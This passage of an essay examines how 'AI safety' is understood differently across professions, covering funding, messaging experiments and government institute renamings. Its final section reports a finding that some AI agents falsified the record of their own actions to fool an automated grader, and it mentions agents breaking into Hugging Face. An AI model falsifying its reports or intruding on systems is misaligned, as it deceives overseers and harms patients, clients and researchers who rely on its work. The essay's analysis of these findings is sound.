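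Häggström also argues that if AI could kill everyone, alignment research deserves money even if ethics gets less as a result. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the funding pool. Many ethicists would reject the premise, in which case they disagree with Häggström about how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts the premise can still think the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

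The argument that applicants compete for funding is strongest within a single organisation over a short period. Once a funder has set aside $40 million, every grant leaves less for the other applicants. Staff time is limited too. Coefficient Giving stopped taking governance applications partly because it wanted its staff to look for gaps in the field themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute may be a better example. In 2024, under its old name, it announced grants for "systemic AI safety", which Computer Weekly describes as understanding and reducing AI's impacts at the level of society. A year later it launched the Alignment Project, which has a much narrower focus. The project later grew by £12 million when new partners joined, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. A researcher who studies AI's effects on schools could reasonably feel that the institute had shifted to other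 work, but there is no sign that OpenAI would otherwise have given its £5.6 million to research on schools.

NSF's programme shows how money can also flow between communities. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards as support for "user safety", though one of the programme's partners was a philanthropy that worries a great deal about AI takeover. A supporter would say that the partnership brought private money into public science, while a critic would say that it drew a public agency towards a private funder's priorities. Both could be right, but we would need to know what NSF would have budgeted without the partnership to tell which effect was larger.

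Alignment and patient safety do not seem to compete for a fixed pool of money. Congress authorised AHRQ to support research on health care, so AHRQ could hardly have spent the money on research into models that deceive their developers. Shutting down the Alignment Project would not reopen AHRQ's call either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the phrase "compartmentalized coexistence" for one way of dealing with the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics, and it describes these funders well. It also describes how Coefficient Giving keeps its health call separate from its fund for catastrophic risks.

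Total spending would be a better test, but the available figures measure different things. AHRQ said in 2024 that it had funded more than 50 projects with an AI component, about 17% of its digital health programme's new grants since 2020. Those projects include tools for sorting emergency patients and managing diabetes as well as studies of safety. HTN (2026), a health technology news site, reports £8 million from NIHR for six AI and digital projects, an average of about £1.3 million each. The Alignment Project's 60 grants average at most £450,000. These figures don't show that money moved from one field to the other.

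### Does the mismatch cost alignment research money?

The mismatch could affect funding in at least two ways. A health funder might dismiss a good proposal on deceptive AI models because its reviewers take "safety" to mean patient safety. Or a psychologist who studies how people supervise machines might never apply to an alignment fund because "AI safety" sounds like a job for programmers. Both are plausible, but nobody appears to have documented either.

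Evidence from the alignment funders weakly suggests the opposite. Coefficient Giving said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications, which suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money. The Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute had planned another round for the summer of 2026, but later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason there, and no evidence links the change to what people think "safety" means. These figures also would not include funders who were put off by the term.

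The Alignment Project's own records could help settle the question. It turned down about 700 proposals at the first stage, where relevance was one of five criteria, and funded 60 of the 101 it shortlisted. The institute has published the winners but not success rates by discipline. If, for example, 200 of the applications came from health and social scientists and five of those won, while 55 of the other 600 did, the success rates would be 2.5% and about 9%. That gap could mean that reviewers had a narrow idea of safety, or that the 200 proposals were worse. Reviewers' comments would help to show which. If many wrote that a study was sound but "not alignment", their definition of safety would explain the gap.

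This would mostly show how much funding other professions lose because of the mismatch. To find out how much alignment researchers lose, someone would have to look at their rejected applications to health and science agencies. A cleaner test would be an experiment in which a funder gives reviewers the same proposal under two descriptions, one about AI safety and one about human oversight of AI, and compares the scores. For the dispute with AI ethics, the most useful evidence would be several years of budgets from the same funders, along with what their staff say they would have funded if the alignment programmes had not existed.

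## How the mismatch affects communication

When people in different professions discuss AI safety, the conversation can go wrong in at least three ways. A listener may give a word the meaning it has in their own job, take a warning about the future as a dismissal of present harms, or agree with a slogan but not with the policy behind it.

### Three misunderstandings

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Computing, whose readers include many IT workers, reported in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* that the institute would stop focusing on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. In an IT department, "security" usually means keeping hackers out, but the first examples in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* were chemical and biological weapons. Ten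 days later, Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, said in *AI Security Institute* that the institute would also be critical to dealing with risks from "the models themselves".

Talk of AI's future risks can sound like a dismissal of its present ones. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and its conclusion, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, contrasts "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". People can warn of extinction without ignoring bias. But the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023, compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention AI's present harms. A reader who works on those harms could reasonably feel dismissed. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*,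 by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, goes further and suggests that company heads saw how powerful the extinction story was and promoted it.

People who worry about extinction can feel dismissed too. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a study of public opinion, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls that phrase "beyond obnoxious", though it welcomes the study's finding.

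The May 2023 statement also shows how people can endorse the same words and want different policies. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but not how to reduce it. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated it that September. According to AlgorithmWatch, she praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The doctors who warned about AI in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 could also have signed the statement, but they wanted a moratorium on self-improving AI.

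The word "safety" can hide the same disagreement. In September 2026, President Trump and technology executives agreed on a voluntary framework. TechSpot's headline was *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), while Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, wrote that the executives agreed to "self-police". Someone who supports AI safety because they want binding rules might welcome TechSpot's headline and dislike Leong's description, though both refer to the same agreement.

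### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly about psychology, so experiments can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

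Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

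| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 effect looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Judging by that study's p-value, the true effect there could plausibly range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction was probably small.

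Ratings are a weak test of distraction, however, because a person can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a newspaper can lead with only one story and a minister may have time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the result is therefore evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, regulators' attention and funding.

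*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers some of the steps in that larger argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment made people worry more about extinction. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms. We can't tell from Hoes and Gilardi's participants whether that has happened.

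### Which messages persuade the public

A message that doesn't distract people may still fail to persuade them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 American adults in October 2025 which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 (three on each of six themes), and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

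This method shows which messages people prefer, not whether any of them would change what people do, and there was no control group. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, which is a small sample. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so three better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

The paper's lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly aims to mobilise the public. It proposes winning support by talking about everyday harms, then turning that support into rules that also reduce existential risk. That could work if the same rules address both, as independent audits might. The campaign could also recruit people who sign a petition about jobs and later find they don't want its other policies.

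Concrete examples also helped in tests by the research firm Engagious, in which people turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The July script supported its warning of catastrophe with quotations from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the quotations with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

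The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the story may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". People who disagree about the danger may therefore agree on a remedy if the speaker specifies it.

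A whole evening on extinction seems to change people's views more, at least among those who choose to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed. The study had no control group, and it can't show how much of the change would last or how much came from people giving the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

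Some critics say that describing AI in human terms, with words such as "hallucination", makes people misjudge it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 718 Americans who had read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions described the systems in human terms and half avoided doing so. The evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of 13 measures, including who should be responsible for harm, and was inconclusive on the other.

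Another 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, and their opinion of AI's effect on society became more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, but this ratio, called the Bayes factor, doesn't measure how far opinions moved. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change. The articles did not clearly increase fear of losing control of AI.

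None of these tests set out to sample clinicians, lawyers or scientists. Severin Field's experiment with AI experts came closest to testing professionals, and found no statistically significant shifts. Professionals may react differently from the public because they already use words like "safety" and "security" in their work. A story about a real incident might also persuade a safety engineer less than it persuades a focus group, since an engineer would ask how often such incidents happen.

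### Should "AI safety" mean less?

The March 2024 Semafor article that warned about "woke AI" also contains more general arguments for narrowing the term "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because they are different problems. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the article, compares AI safety with the work of the US agency that protects employees from injury. If that agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions, it would probably do all of these things badly.

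Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies in the same article that safety always had a broad meaning. Nelson says that academics and companies' trust and safety teams used that meaning when they did the early work, and that the British institute tried to narrow it. Nelson adds that problems such as fraud against older people, harm to young people's mental health and surveillance of workers "all have some bipartisan support".

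That last point answers the worry about politics well, since a term that covers fraud against pensioners need not sound partisan. Albergotti's comparison supports dividing the work more than it supports narrowing the meaning of "safety". Aviation safety and road safety often have separate regulators, and few people confuse them, because the first word identifies what is covered. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly suggests in the article that people say "deepfakes" when they mean deepfakes.

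Separate terms would help most when people support one aim and oppose another. Someone may strongly support testing whether a model can help build a weapon but strongly oppose limits on what chatbots can say about politics. If a pollster asks whether that person supports "AI safety", both yes and no are misleading. Separate terms also have a drawback, because a shared term can act as a boundary object that helps groups with different priorities work together. But a coalition can keep "AI safety" as its title and still name each aim when it asks for money or a new law.

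### Two governments drop the word

The British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but they gave different reasons.

The British government said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle told Parliament other parts of the department were dealing with. He also said the institute's work "won't change" and the name matched the priorities its staff had "always focussed on".

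That is not quite right, because the institute had earlier treated bias as relevant to safety and offered grants for research on AI's effects on society. But it kept working on alignment under its new name, and launched the Alignment Project five months after the change.

Some outsiders saw a larger change. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described the government as moving from "safety" towards "national security". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) cited the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI",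 which fits both its old name and its new one.

The American change went further in June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

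According to Semafor, the old institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The new centre's tasks still included testing for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also included assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in those of adversaries, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In March 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the centre, listed five focus areas for it. Two were about helping people adopt American AI, one was about competition with China, and two were about security.

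Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, sees the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports the opposite view, that the centre continues the institute's "core mission". The continued testing supports MacKenzie's account, but the rest of the list fits Carvao's better. The centre also has a reason to prefer good news about American AI, because it helps to sell it abroad.

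The centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026, Trump ordered a change from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Even NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

Alignment researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond uses the new term in nearly that sense, for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts, and contrasts them with spam filters. A hospital looking for federal guidance on its AI scribe may now find that guidance under a term that alignment researchers associate with a machine nobody can control.

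The centre's name may matter less than what it can do. According to PBS News, officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, though NIST is inviting comments on one of the centre's draft documents until February 2027.

### One finding for three professions

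Suppose an alignment researcher wants to tell other professionals about models that game their grading. Wijk and colleagues, for example, found that some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own actions to fool an automated scorer. The table translates this finding for three listeners.

| | For a clinician | For a lawyer | For a scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A scribe that learned to satisfy an automated checker might record an examination that never happened | An AI agent's log might list checks that it never made | An AI agent might report an analysis that it never ran |
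| Person harmed | The patient whom the next clinician treats from the note | The client whose case depends on the work | Researchers who build on the result, and people who later rely on it |
| Evidence | Agents did this in a hacking test; nobody has shown that a scribe does it for the same reason | Investigators found altered records and read the agents' written reasoning; no court has tested the evidence | About 7% of agents in some 1,300 transcripts from one company did this, though only in small trials |
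| Who must act | The supplier says what it rewarded in training; the hospital compares notes with recordings | The lawyer checks the sources instead of the log; the firm buys tools whose logs the AI can't edit | The team reruns the analysis from the raw data; the journal asks for the code |

The clinician's version adds a patient and a remedy that a hospital could start next week. It sounds plausible because Fox and colleagues found a scribe's note of this kind, but that scribe may simply have made a mistake. The version also takes behaviour seen in a hacking test and places it in a clinic, without evidence that it occurs there. It may also encourage the hospital to add another automated checker, which a later model could learn to satisfy in the same way.

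The lawyer's version makes clear who has to do what but leaves out the cause. A lawyer who looks up every source is protected from a false log and has little reason to ask how training produced it. The word "falsified" can also cause misunderstanding. An alignment researcher may use it only to describe what the agents did, while a lawyer may hear a claim about intent, which can decide a case. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made little difference to whom the public held responsible, but they didn't test lawyers.

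The scientist's version is the most careful about the evidence and the least alarming. A scientist might treat 7% as an error rate to allow for, as with a faulty thermometer. But unlike a thermometer, a model may behave differently when there are signs that it will be checked.

None of the three versions mentions that a more capable model might do the same thing without anyone noticing, which is the main reason alignment researchers care about the finding. The speaker could add this in a sentence, after explaining what might happen to the patient, the client or the research. Judging by Hoes and Gilardi's results, the addition is unlikely to make listeners care much less about the immediate harm. The Engagious groups suggest that it would be more believable after a real incident than after a quotation from someone who runs an AI company.
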